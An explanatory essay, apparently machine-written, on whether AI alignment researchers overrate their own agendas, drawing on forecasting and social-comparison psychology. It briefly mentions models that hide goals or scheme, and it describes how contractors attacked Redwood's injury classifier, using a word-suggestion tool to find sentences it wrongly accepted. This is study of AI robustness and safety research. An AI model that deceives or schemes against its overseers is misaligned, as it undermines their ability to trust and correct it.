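# Do alignment researchers overrate progress in their own research agenda?

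## What the claim says and what would count as overrating

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The field divides into research agendas, each with its own methods and account of how it would help solve alignment. Agendas compete for researchers and money, and most judgements of an agenda's prospects come from the people working on it. One hypothesis is that these people overrate their agenda because they watch their own gains closely and see little of anyone else's.

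Five agendas illustrate the range of alignment research. Interpretability researchers study a trained model's internals to work out what it is computing and why. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot check unaided, for instance by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones or by having AI systems debate it. Evaluation researchers test how models behave, and some of them, the alignment auditors, probe a model for hidden goals or for habits such as flattery. Alignment training changes the model itself. Developers may train it on people's preferences between its answers or use written principles to generate the feedback, which are two of the methods described in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026). Agent foundations, the most theoretical of the five, seeks a mathematical account of goals and agency that would hold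 for any intelligent system, including ones nobody has built.

### Why outsiders rely on insiders

Alignment has no agreed measure of progress. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, a post by a member of Anthropic's alignment science team, contrasts alignment with other branches of machine learning. People who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and they agree that work which lowers it is probably progress. Alignment researchers argue about whether debate or interpretability is promising, and they defer to a few prominent figures who do not all agree with each other. Their main feedback on a project is how well readers receive the paper. A commenter on the post objects that great science introduces new concepts, which existing scores cannot compare with the old ones, so a common measure might steer people away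 from the most valuable work.

Progress in alignment is hard to judge partly because nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, make this point in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* and describe what the field does instead. Researchers run honesty tests, read signals from inside the model, experiment on models deliberately given a flaw, and then judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues count the choice between research directions among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Physicists made mistakes of this kind too, believing for decades in a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiment and better theory corrected them. In alignment, the correction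 might arrive only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

Some research agendas do have numerical measures of progress. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lists several in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Researchers on scalable oversight measure how much of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model a method recovers. Before a model goes on sale, an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and a second model grades the result. These scores can't be converted into one another. Even within one narrow family of techniques, which disturb a model's internal activity to bring out hidden behaviour, each group has built its own test, according to the post on auditing, so the methods are hard to compare.

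Researchers may also accept the same experimental results but disagree about whether the field has advanced, because they have different goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that are all called alignment: systems that do their tasks reliably, systems that do not worsen harmful social trends, and systems that do not try to take over. A technique that stops a chatbot from inventing facts is progress for anyone who wants reliable tools. Someone worried about takeover may count it as a loss unless it comes with other safeguards, because a more competent system is also better able to scheme.

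An outsider who wants to check all this has a lot to read. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organises some 800 links into agendas, with the standing criticisms of each. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are specialists in almost none of it. Journalists tend to ask the researchers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), for example, reports Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that political will and heavy investment could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Outsiders probably depend on researchers more for some kinds of work than for others. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) distinguishes empirical alignment work, which resembles the normal science that people have a good record of evaluating, from conceptual work, which is harder to judge. If that is right, outsiders need insiders' word more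 on agent foundations than on evaluations.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that researchers overrate their own agenda runs as follows.

1. Researchers see the small gains in their own agenda as they happen.
2. They see few of the gains that other agendas make.
3. They judge prospects absolutely, by asking how one agenda is doing by itself.
4. They then treat this absolute judgement as if it were relative, so that "ours is going well" turns into "ours is going better than theirs".

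The conclusion is that they rank their own agenda higher than it belongs. No study appears to have tested this directly.

Somebody who has followed one agenda for years should have a more precise estimate of its progress than of any other agenda's, but that estimate need not be higher, because she has seen the failures too. Leike reports that his group aimed its scalable oversight research at hard-to-check tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little headway, without really knowing why. Insiders learn about such failures long before anyone else. Familiarity with an agenda therefore leads researchers to overrate it only if they notice or remember gains more readily than disappointments, or if they assume that gains they haven't seen elsewhere didn't happen. A researcher can avoid the second mistake without reading more papers by assuming that other groups have had about as many good months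 as her own.

An absolute judgement of progress is also harmless, as long as it isn't used to compare agendas. Suppose an interpretability researcher builds her estimate from the details of her own project, which forecasters call taking the inside view, and concludes that interpretability has come a long way. She has made no claim about other agendas, such as debate. The problem arises if a funder asks her where the next million dollars should go and she answers from the same impression. The step from absolute to relative judgement is therefore the weakest part of the argument and the part that most needs evidence. Researchers may take that step, but they may equally well notice that the funder has asked a different question and say that they don't know.

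### Progress, prospects and importance

"How is your agenda doing?" can mean at least three things. Progress is how far an agenda has come towards its own stated aims. Prospects are its chance of achieving those aims in time to matter. Importance is how much it would help if it succeeded. The claim is mainly about prospects, though researchers' day-to-day attention is on progress.

A research agenda can make real progress while the problem it is meant to solve remains unsolved. Leike describes real progress in 2025: the models Anthropic released in September and November did better on automated audits than those released in May, and one kind of misbehaviour by AI agents fell to roughly zero after fairly simple changes in training. He is more optimistic than he has ever been. But he also says that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models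 produce, and that the problem of aligning systems beyond human understanding remains unsolved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) adds that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement does not match the higher stakes that come with the new capabilities. An agenda could therefore make progress every year and still fall further behind what the world needs from it.

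Importance matters as soon as somebody has to choose. Take two agendas with invented figures. Interpretability has a 30% chance of success, and success would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Agent foundations has a 5% chance, and success would lower it by 10 points. The expected reductions are

0.30 × 1 = 0.3 points for interpretability, and
0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points for agent foundations.

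An interpretability researcher who thought her agenda was more likely to succeed would be right, but she would be wrong, at least on these figures, to call it the better investment. Checking her estimate of its chances would not expose this mistake. The importance of the field as a whole can also be disputed. Großmann argues that well-aligned systems could still do severe damage through their interactions with each other and with human institutions, so even complete technical success would leave much of the danger in place.

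### Overestimation and overplacement

The word "overrate" is also ambiguous. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish several kinds of overconfidence, two of which matter here. A student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three has overestimated his score. A student who believes her score was the best in the class, when half the class did better, has overplaced it. By their definition, believing that one did better than others counts as overplacement only if the actual scores don't justify the belief.

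The same distinction applies to agendas. Suppose three teams each work on a different agenda, and each agenda's true chance of success is 10%.

| Case | True chance of each agenda | Each team's estimate for its own | Each team's estimate for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone overestimates, nobody misplaces | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Nobody overestimates, everyone overplaces | 10% | 8% | 4% |

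Suppose three teams each work on a different agenda, and each agenda has a 10% chance of success. If every team gives all three agendas a 30% chance, their estimates are three times too high, but they correctly rate the agendas as equal, and a funder who split the money evenly on their advice would be right to do so. If each team instead gives its own agenda 8% and the other two 4%, it is too pessimistic about all three but still wrongly ranks its own first. A funder who listened to only one team would then send the money to that team.

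The claim is about overplacement, which here means ranking one's own agenda too high relative to others. A list of missed milestones would support it only weakly, because it would show that researchers expected too much of their agenda but show little about how they ranked it. Pessimism does not refute the claim either. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers generally do not think current research is on track to solve the problem, but each of them could still think their own agenda is more promising than the others. There is also some reason to doubt that researchers who are too hopeful about their agenda must be ranking it too high. Alignment is a difficult task, and in the research that Moore and Healy review, people facing difficult tasks tend to overestimate their own performance yet believe that they did worse than others.

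### "Useful" and "sufficient"

Arguments about agendas often confuse whether an agenda is useful with whether it is sufficient. An agenda is useful if it makes alignment more likely to go well, and sufficient if its success would solve alignment. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assesses interpretability on both counts in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He wants humanity to put more effort into it, but thinks it would solve the hard part of the problem only if three conditions held: (1) the tools kept working on fairly difficult concepts inside a system whose abilities had suddenly and sharply increased, (2) people could point that kind of system at a goal of their choosing, and (3) the tools gave people enough understanding to do so. He is sceptical of all three, and considers the progress at the time consistent with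 interpretability never solving the hard part.

The verdicts are easy to confuse because laboratory evidence mostly bears on usefulness. Each time a new tool finds a flaw that older tools missed, researchers have a good reason to call the work useful, and after enough successes they may begin to think it will work. Critics can make the opposite mistake and conclude that the work is worthless because it will not solve alignment. A dispute of this kind runs through *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, a 2026 thread on the forum LessWrong about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligence. One participant replies that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, and that incremental methods count even if they do not scale indefinitely. Another answers that adjusting a current model's instructions is fine but has little to do with the final problem. They may disagree less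 about what the work achieves than about whether it must solve the final problem, or only be useful, to count as "alignment".

Some insiders judge separately whether alignment work is useful and whether it is sufficient. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned and still calls the problem unsolved. A survey that asks only how promising each agenda is doesn't separate the two questions. A respondent may judge her own agenda by whether it is useful, since she can list the ways it helps, and every other agenda by whether it is sufficient, since she mainly knows the famous objections to it. She would then rate her own agenda highest even if all her beliefs about the agendas were correct.

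### When ranking one's own agenda first is no mistake

Researchers who each rank their own agenda first are not necessarily biased, because they may be answering different questions. Suppose there are five agendas with different prospects. If every researcher says her own has the best prospects, four of the five groups must be wrong, but all five could be right if each researcher means the agenda where she can contribute most. A mathematician who has never trained a large model might add far more to agent foundations than to alignment training, and can sensibly call agent foundations the best agenda to work on while admitting that it has the smaller chance of success. Her ranking becomes an error only when she, or a funder who quotes her, takes it as advice for the whole field.

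A researcher may also know more about her agenda than outsiders do. She has evidence they mostly lack, including unpublished results, failed attempts and a sense of which obstacles are giving way. If she rates her agenda above the outside consensus, the consensus could be wrong. A participant in the LessWrong thread remarks that people inside the AI companies probably have relevant private information but "also extra incentive/selection problems". The same job brings better information and worse incentives, so a high rating alone does not show which produced it.

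### What would show an error

The natural starting point is to have the same people rate every agenda, their own and the others', on one question with a fixed meaning. Simple averages will not do, because some raters are generous and some agendas really are better. With two teams, A and B, let r(A,B) be the rating that team A gives to agenda B. If both teams favour their own agenda by the same amount d, then

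d = ½ × {[r(A,A) − r(A,B)] − [r(B,A) − r(B,B)]}.

Suppose team A gives its own agenda 7 and B's agenda 5, while team B gives both agendas 6. The formula yields ½ × (2 − 0) = 1. A team's generosity doesn't affect the result, because adding two points to all its ratings would leave both differences unchanged. Both teams implicitly think A's agenda is one point better, and each team adds one point for its own agenda, which is the own-agenda difference.

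A positive own-agenda difference would show that the teams disagree but not who is right, since insiders might give higher ratings because they know more. People also choose agendas they already believe in, so testing whether working on an agenda raises their opinion of it would require ratings from before and after they joined.

Showing that the ratings are wrong requires comparing them with what happened. Researchers would have to record many forecasts, for their own agenda and for others, with dates and tests of success that both sides accept in advance. If five teams each gave their agenda a 30% chance and all five failed, that would prove little, because even if 30% were right and the agendas succeeded or failed independently, all five would fail about 17% of the time (0.7^5). Two successes in twenty agendas would make a much stronger case for overestimation, since a true rate of 30%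 would produce two or fewer less than 4% of the time. To establish overplacement, the forecasts would also have to get the order wrong, with researchers ranking their own agenda above others that went on to do better. Few agendas in the field have run long enough, with definite enough aims, for anyone to score such forecasts. Importance is even harder to check, because an agenda aimed at superhuman systems may meet all its milestones before anyone finds out whether meeting them helped.

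## Inside and outside views of a research project

There are few alignment forecasts to score, so the closest evidence comes from psychologists who study how people forecast other kinds of projects. They contrast the inside view with the outside view. An inside view is an estimate based on the details of the project. An outside view is based instead on how a set of similar past projects, called a reference class, turned out.

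### The curriculum project

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who named the two views with Amos Tversky, came upon the distinction in a meeting. He and Dan Lovallo tell the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and a LessWrong post, *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, reproduces the passage. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. The team had worked for about a year and made some progress when he asked everyone to write down how many more months they needed to finish a complete draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers, including his own, ranged from 18 to 30 months.

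He then asked a team member who was an expert on curriculum development how long other teams had taken from the same stage when they too had started without an existing curriculum. After a long silence, the expert replied that about 40% of them had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought this team was slightly below average in resources and potential.

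The team finished about eight years later, so even the most cautious of the written estimates was less than a third of the true figure. According to *The outside view*, a chapter of course notes on decision-making, nobody ever used the curriculum, and the expert's own estimate, made moments before he described how similar teams had fared, had been about the same as everyone else's. He already knew about those teams but hadn't connected that knowledge with the question. His colleagues didn't dispute his figures, but they stopped discussing the forecast and carried on without acting on them.

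A participant chose this one story because it illustrates his theory, and the expert in it was working from memory. The story is more useful for explaining the two views than for estimating how often the inside view goes wrong.

### Why plans come out too hopeful

Experiments give a better idea of how often. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure to have finished an academic project. *Planning Fallacy*, a LessWrong essay that summarises this research, gives the results:

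| How sure the students were of finishing by the date | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 75% | 19% |
| 99% | 45% |

More than half the students missed a completion date they had been almost certain they would meet. Psychologists use the term "planning fallacy" for this tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take.

In the usual explanation, people plan a project by imagining a sequence of steps from the present to the finished product, each of which may look realistic. But suppose a project has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of going to plan. The chance that all ten go to plan is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The whole project is therefore unlikely to go to plan, even though the planner has judged every step correctly.

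Planning in more detail doesn't necessarily make predictions more accurate. Buehler and his colleagues asked one group of people to describe exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and this group expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, who only had to name a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

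Planners also leave out obstacles. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people for a realistic "best guess" and a "best case" of when they would finish a task, and the two sets of answers were indistinguishable. A careful planner can add time for the problems she foresees, but not for problems that haven't occurred to her. The outside view allows for these because earlier teams ran into unforeseen problems too, and their completion times include the delay.

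People often know how similar work went but treat that experience as irrelevant. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they usually finished such work, the students said one day before the deadline. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo describe a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. Researchers may find this especially tempting because a research project is supposed to be new, so they can dismiss earlier teams' failures on the grounds that those teams lacked the new method.

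These studies concern tasks that people knew how to finish, whereas an alignment project may turn out to be impossible. The 40% of curriculum teams that gave up may therefore be a better guide to research than any of the shopping dates. Delay alone can also make an agenda fail. If developers will need a method in five years, a team that expects to finish in three and takes eight will deliver it too late.

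People may also give hopeful forecasts without believing them. A commenter on *Planning Fallacy* quotes an account of an experiment in which people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias, which suggests that some forecasters are trying to make a good impression. *The outside view* cites Bent Flyvbjerg's finding that cost forecasts were typically out by 44% for rail projects and 20% for roads, but the forecasters often wanted the projects approved, so they may not have believed their own numbers. An alignment researcher writing a grant proposal has a similar incentive, and if she promises too much, a funder can't tell from the proposal whether she has fooled herself.

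### Overestimation without overplacement

The planning fallacy can explain why researchers overestimate their own agenda's prospects, but it does not by itself explain why they would rank that agenda above others. Researchers on other agendas also make plans and should be overoptimistic in the same way.

Suppose an interpretability team and a debate team each expect to reach an important goal in two years, but each will need six. An interpretability researcher who takes the debate team's forecast at face value will be far too optimistic about both agendas, but she won't overrate her own relative to the other.

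A researcher will overrate her own agenda relative to other people's if she forecasts hers from the inside and theirs from the outside. That could easily happen. *Planning Fallacy* reports that experienced outsiders, who know fewer of the details but remember similar cases, are often much less optimistic than the people doing the work, and much more accurate. If she forecasts from the outside that debate will take six years, and from the inside that her own agenda will take two, she will believe that hers is four years ahead.

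In this example she is right about debate and wrong only about interpretability. Reading more of the debate team's papers would not help her, and might make her wrong about debate too if she came to share their optimism. The original hypothesis is that researchers err because they see too little of other agendas, but her error comes entirely from how she forecasts her own. She could correct it by judging interpretability the way she already judges debate.

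It isn't clear that alignment researchers judge other agendas this way. An experienced outsider is accurate because she remembers how comparable projects went, but someone who has spent her career on interpretability may not know how past debate projects went. She might picture the debate team's plan as they describe it and arrive at the same two-year estimate, or she might dismiss it after reading one good objection. The experiments on planning compare people's forecasts with what happened to their own tasks, so they don't show how researchers judge other agendas.

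### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in 2021, ran an alignment project that shows how insiders and outsiders can disagree about the same work. Redwood studied adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers then train the model on those failures. Redwood hoped this might one day prevent rare but catastrophic mistakes by powerful AI systems.

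*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to reject that sentence if it described or implied an injury. The choice of injuries was arbitrary. The team wanted a task simple enough to let them reach a level of reliability that machine-learning researchers rarely study. Contractors attacked the classifier by writing sentences that involved an injury but that it would accept. Some used a tool that suggested replacement words and showed which would most lower the classifier's injury score. The team trained the classifier on these sentences, and the contractors attacked it again.

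The team achieved its impressive-looking headline result before any adversarial training. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences contained a new injury. Setting the original classifier to reject anything slightly suspicious cut that to about 0.003%, and threw out a third of the sentences with almost no loss of quality. After adversarial training the rate was 0.002%, but the 0.003% rested on only two failures, so the difference could easily be chance. The training did more against deliberate attacks, as contractors with the tool found failures at about half the earlier rate.

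In September 2022, four months after the paper, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, published a much less favourable account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, but had fallen "well short of that target". Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, had since used the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, for which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of an injury. This took him about 40 minutes. Ziegler also suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the contractors' style, and so had not become much more robust to anything else. He wrote that the tone of Redwood's first blog post had been too positive, and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished.

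The insiders admitted that they had overstated their progress. It is harder to say whether they had also misjudged the project's prospects. They were aiming for a system that never fails, but a team can aim for something that it thinks it has only a 10% chance of achieving, and they don't appear to have published a probability at the start. They corrected the record themselves, and one commenter thought the correction was too harsh on the work.

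Ziegler's explanation of the failure is a good example of the inside view. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, so the classifier never trained on flagrant ones. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with their best tool. The task was a poor choice, because a classifier could fail by not understanding a sentence, and that kind of failure is weak evidence of whether a capable system would misbehave. He concluded that the results gave little evidence about what better-run projects on more tractable tasks could achieve, and he still called adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent catastrophic failures.

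A sceptic will recognise this pattern from studies of planning, in which people blame a failed attempt on its particular circumstances and so keep their next forecast high. But the team's reasons may also be correct. Each describes something the team could change, and someone could test whether the change helped. In any case, Redwood didn't pursue the agenda for long. By March 2023, outside critics understood that it had largely dropped the project.

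### Which earlier projects were similar?

Those critics call the failure "wholly unsurprising" in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by two technical AI safety researchers and several others. Their reference class was the effort to defend image classifiers against adversarial attacks, which hundreds or thousands of researchers had worked on for almost a decade. The best defences still gave less than 50% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, when an attacker made changes that people could barely see. The critics add that Redwood had chosen a harder problem, because its attackers could write whatever they liked.

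Another candidate for comparison was the work on text that Ziegler and colleagues had named as closest to theirs. In one earlier project, people wrote messages to get past a filter for offensive speech, and the researchers trained the filter on the messages that got through. Other groups had built datasets from sentences that people wrote to fool language models. Some readers of the critique also thought this work was the better comparison.

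The two records support different forecasts. Someone who went by the image defences would have expected failure. Someone who went by the work on text would have expected a milder outcome, since training on people's attacks had made the filter for offensive speech more robust, though in most such projects people could still find new failures without much trouble. Redwood's result resembles the text record. Neither record gave much reason to expect a classifier that never failed, so the critics' conclusion about Redwood's most ambitious aim holds with either reference class. The choice matters more for a modest aim, such as making attacks take twice as long.

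Philosophers and forecasters call this difficulty the reference-class problem. Any project belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the outside view does not supply a rule for choosing between them. *The outside view* quotes an example from Lovallo and Kahneman about a chemical company that plans to use a new technology to make olefins, a raw material for plastics. The obvious comparison is with existing olefin plants, but the company may get a better forecast from other kinds of chemical plant that also used new technology, if the novelty causes more trouble than the product. To know whether it does, the managers need some understanding of why plants run late, which is the kind of detail the outside view was supposed to let them ignore.

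A narrower reference class contains cases more like the project, but fewer of them. If 25 of 100 earlier projects succeeded, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 17% to 35%. If one of four succeeded, the estimate is still 25%, but the interval runs from about 1% to 81%. Most alignment agendas have few close precedents, so their researchers can choose between a large class of doubtful relevance and one too small to give a useful estimate.

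This freedom to choose a comparison also lets researchers favour their own agendas again. An interpretability researcher can compare her agenda with the reverse engineering of software or with neuroscience, and she may find the more encouraging comparison more natural without noticing why. Her critics have the same freedom. The anonymous essay appeared six months after Ziegler had admitted failure, when anyone looking for a class of similar failures was sure to find one. Before they succeed, successful ambitious projects often resemble earlier failures too. The critics would have a stronger case if they had named the class beforehand and shown that it also correctly predicted the outcomes of other projects.

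Their main complaint was that Redwood's team had read too little of the earlier work and might have found a new approach if it had read more. They didn't say that Redwood should have left the problem alone, but they agreed with Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, that it could have recognised sooner that its methods were unlikely to work. On their account, the outside view would have been useful as a warning to look for what had gone wrong before, even if nobody could turn it into a reliable probability.

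### What people mean by the two terms

Disputes like this one are harder to settle because people use "outside view" for several different things. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that the term has spread far beyond its original meaning and now does more harm than good. He recommends dropping it and naming each practice separately, including reference-class forecasting, analogy, extrapolating a trend, deferring to others and distrusting a claim because it sounds weird. His examples come from what he calls a "fuzzy memory" of hundreds of conversations, so they show that people use the term loosely but not how often.

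His complaint matters because the experiments support only some of these practices. The Japanese students could have made a good forecast from their earlier essays because the next essay was the same sort of task, with the same sort of deadline. The experiments don't show that comparing an alignment agenda with one famous failure produces a good forecast, even if the forecaster calls this the outside view. One proposed test is to ask whether the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. If it does, the forecaster is drawing an analogy, which may still be a good argument but doesn't provide a success rate. The comparison between Redwood's classifier and the image defences was an analogy by this test. The defences all dealt with pictures, and mostly with tiny changes to them, while Redwood dealt with stories in which attackers could write anything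 and the filter was allowed to reject a third of its inputs.

"Inside view" also has a second meaning on forums about AI risk, where it often refers to a view that someone has worked out for herself rather than adopted from people she trusts. A view can fit one meaning without fitting the other. A student who repeats her supervisor's step-by-step plan, with its dates, has an inside view in Kahneman's sense, but she has deferred to her supervisor. If another student collects the records of thirty similar projects and calculates how many succeeded, she has an outside view in Kahneman's sense even though she worked it out herself.

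People who recommend forming an inside view in this newer sense are right to worry about deference. If ten researchers say an agenda is promising, a newcomer may count ten separate opinions, even if nine of the researchers got theirs from the tenth. In a field where many people defer to a few prominent figures, this could make an agenda look far better supported than it is. But the studies of planning give no reason to think an independent thinker will forecast her own project better than someone who defers. She may have a detailed and original plan and still be just as wrong about how long it will take.

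### Why new research needs an inside view

There is also a case for the inside view in its original sense. A researcher who learns that one in ten projects like hers succeeded still has to decide which experiment to run next, and for that she needs a detailed account of how her method works and where it might break. Ziegler used this kind of knowledge, which no record of earlier projects could have supplied, to list what went wrong at Redwood and to propose training on flagrant failures and updating the classifier more often.

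If everyone avoided problems that earlier teams had failed to solve, nobody would discover that a new method could solve them. Someone has to believe, for reasons specific to the new attempt, that it differs from the earlier ones. Most people who believe this will be wrong, but the field may still gain from letting them try, provided that a success would be valuable enough and that they give up reasonably soon when the work isn't going well.

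This argument justifies using the inside view to choose a project and carry it out, but not trusting its estimate of the chance of success. A researcher can have a detailed theory of why her method should work, put its chance of success at 10% because methods like it have usually failed, and start work on it anyway. She may find this harder than believing in the plan, and may find it harder still to tell a funder her estimate. Kahneman's colleagues, who were experts on forecasting, accepted that they had about an even chance of failing, and the only way they found to continue was to stop talking about it.

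## Comparing agendas when only one's own is seen in detail

Other psychologists have directly studied how people rank their own work against somebody else's, which the planning studies don't show. They find that people who try to compare themselves with others mostly just judge themselves. This supports the weakest step in the claim about alignment researchers, from "ours is going well" to "ours is going better than theirs". But in the same experiments, people rank themselves too low on hard tasks, so the habit doesn't always favour one's own side.

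### Judging oneself instead of comparing

Kruger (1999), in *Lake Wobegon be gone!*, asked 37 Cornell students to estimate their percentile among their classmates on eight abilities, where 50 means average. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study with 240 American online workers. The table gives the average percentile each group claimed.

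| Ability | Students, 1999 | Online workers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 59 | 71 |
| Driving | 65 | 65 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64 | 61 |
| Saving money | 62 | 63 |
| Telling jokes | 47 | 52 |
| Playing chess | 28 | 41 |
| Juggling | 27 | 32 |
| Programming | 25 | 41 |

If everyone judged correctly, each average would be about 50. Both groups instead placed themselves too high on the first four abilities, which the students found easy, and too low on the last three. The results for telling jokes could be due to chance.

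The students had also rated their own skill and their classmates' skill separately. For seven of the eight abilities, their ratings of their own skill strongly predicted the percentile they claimed, while their ratings of their classmates' skill hardly mattered. A student who couldn't juggle concluded that she was a worse juggler than her classmates, although most of them couldn't juggle either.

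Difficulty seems to matter mainly because it affects how good people think they are at a task. The online workers rated saving money as harder than telling jokes, yet still thought they were better than most people at saving money. Korbmacher and colleagues found that ratings of difficulty no longer helped to predict the percentiles people gave themselves once ratings of their own skill were taken into account. They also gave other workers easier or harder versions of the same tasks. People who imagined driving an automatic car at home put themselves at the 66th percentile, compared with the 41st for those who imagined driving a manual car abroad, on the other side of the road.

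People make the same mistake when they predict who will win a contest. In *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003) paired 50 students for a trivia game and asked how likely they were to win each of 30 categories. Each category would have one winner, so the two players' chances had to average 50%. Students who answered in percentages gave themselves an average of 63% on easy categories, such as fast food chains, and 19% on hard ones, such as Russian literature. All 50 students were more optimistic about the easy categories.

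In another of their experiments, 89 students imagined that they wanted to finish in the top half of a class. 70 students thought an exam meant for graduate students would lower their chances, and only 2 thought it would raise them. 45 thought that adding ten points to everyone's score would help them, although it would leave the order of the class unchanged. The effect also appeared in betting. In a poker experiment with 97 students, players bet 23% to 29% more chips in rounds with wild cards, which were equally likely to help their opponents. They bet more even before they had seen their own cards.

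Alignment researchers may react to shared good news in the same way. Suppose a company lets outsiders examine the inner workings of a new model, and this helps every agenda equally. An interpretability researcher thinks of the experiments she can run and becomes more confident that interpretability will overtake adversarial training, while an adversarial training researcher thinks of the new attacks he can try and becomes more confident of the opposite. Both may be right that the release helps, but it gives neither a reason to rank their own agenda higher.

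### Egocentrism and focalism

Two likely reasons people neglect the other side of a comparison are egocentrism, the tendency to give one's own case more weight than other people's whatever the question, and focalism, the tendency to concentrate on whichever case the question names. When someone asks a researcher about her own agenda's prospects, both tendencies lead her to think about that agenda, so we can't tell from her answer which is at work.

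Windschitl and colleagues separated them by varying the question. They told 160 students that they were about to play a trivia game, then asked half to estimate their own chances of winning and half to estimate their opponent's.

| Whose chance of winning? | Easy categories | Hard categories |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 55% | 25% |
| The opponent's | 48% | 57% |

If focalism were the only cause, students in the second group would have thought about their opponent's knowledge and expected the opponent to do better on easy categories. Instead, they expected the opponent to do worse, which points to egocentrism. But if egocentrism were the only cause, the gap between easy and hard categories would have been the same size in both groups, only reversed. It was 30 points in the first group and 9 in the second. If the two effects add, egocentrism accounts for about 20 points and focalism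 for about 10, since their sum is 30 and their difference is roughly 9.

The wording of a question about agendas could therefore change the answer. A funder who asks an interpretability researcher how her agenda compares with debate draws her attention to interpretability. Asking how debate compares with interpretability draws her attention to debate instead, so focalism may offset some of her egocentrism.

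The students in this experiment knew that the hard categories would be hard for their opponents too, rating their own knowledge of them at 2.1 out of 7 and their opponent's at 2.5. But they made little use of this knowledge when they estimated their chances. A researcher might likewise agree, if asked, that other agendas have had as good a year as hers, and still rank her own first because she gives that belief too little weight.

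### When people can see both sides equally well

Focusing on one's own case may be partly sensible, because people usually know more about it. Someone who is sure she knows nothing about Mesopotamia, and can only guess what her opponent knows, has reason to rely on what she is sure of.

If this explains the neglect, people should make smaller errors when they know more about the other side. Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues tested this with a war game in *The rational side of egocentrism in social comparisons* (2008). They told 150 students that each would command an army against another student, and showed them ratings of attributes such as tanks, morale and supplies. The two armies were always equally strong, both powerful in some games and both weak in others. Every student saw ten ratings of their own army, but some saw ten of the enemy's and the rest saw only one.

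| Ratings of the enemy's army | Chance of winning, both armies strong | Chance of winning, both armies weak |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 54% |
| Ten | 52% | 57% |

Students who knew little about the enemy were more confident when both armies were strong. When they knew as much about the enemy as about their own army, the difference shrank to five points, which could be chance.

The effect can also occur when people compare two others and know one of them better. In a second experiment, Kruger and colleagues asked 32 students to predict a trivia contest between someone they had known at high school and a stranger sitting next to them. The students gave the acquaintance a 62% chance of winning on easy categories and 45% on hard ones. A researcher could therefore favour a neighbouring agenda that she knows well, even if she has never worked on it.

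Knowing more about a competitor can reduce the error without removing it. When Windschitl and colleagues asked students to imagine playing against a stranger, the students' estimated chances of winning differed by 32 points between easy and hard categories. Against a close friend, the difference was 11 points. An alignment researcher who reads widely and talks to other groups is probably closer to the student playing a friend, so these experiments suggest that she would make a smaller error than someone who reads only about their own agenda.

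### When people want one side to win

Researchers also want their agenda to succeed, but that doesn't necessarily make them overrate it. In *Team allegiance can lead to both optimistic and pessimistic predictions*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) randomly divided 88 students into teams of two, supposedly according to their taste in abstract paintings. Each student's teammate would play a trivia game against someone from another team, and students could win money if their team did well. Half the students estimated their teammate's chances and half estimated the opponent's.

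On easy categories, the students gave their teammate a 65% chance of winning and the opponent 54%. On hard categories, they gave their teammate 33% and the opponent 40%, so they had no general tendency to expect their preferred side to win. Wanting the teammate to win seems to have made them think harder about what the teammate knew, which raised their estimate when the topic was easy and lowered it when the topic was hard.

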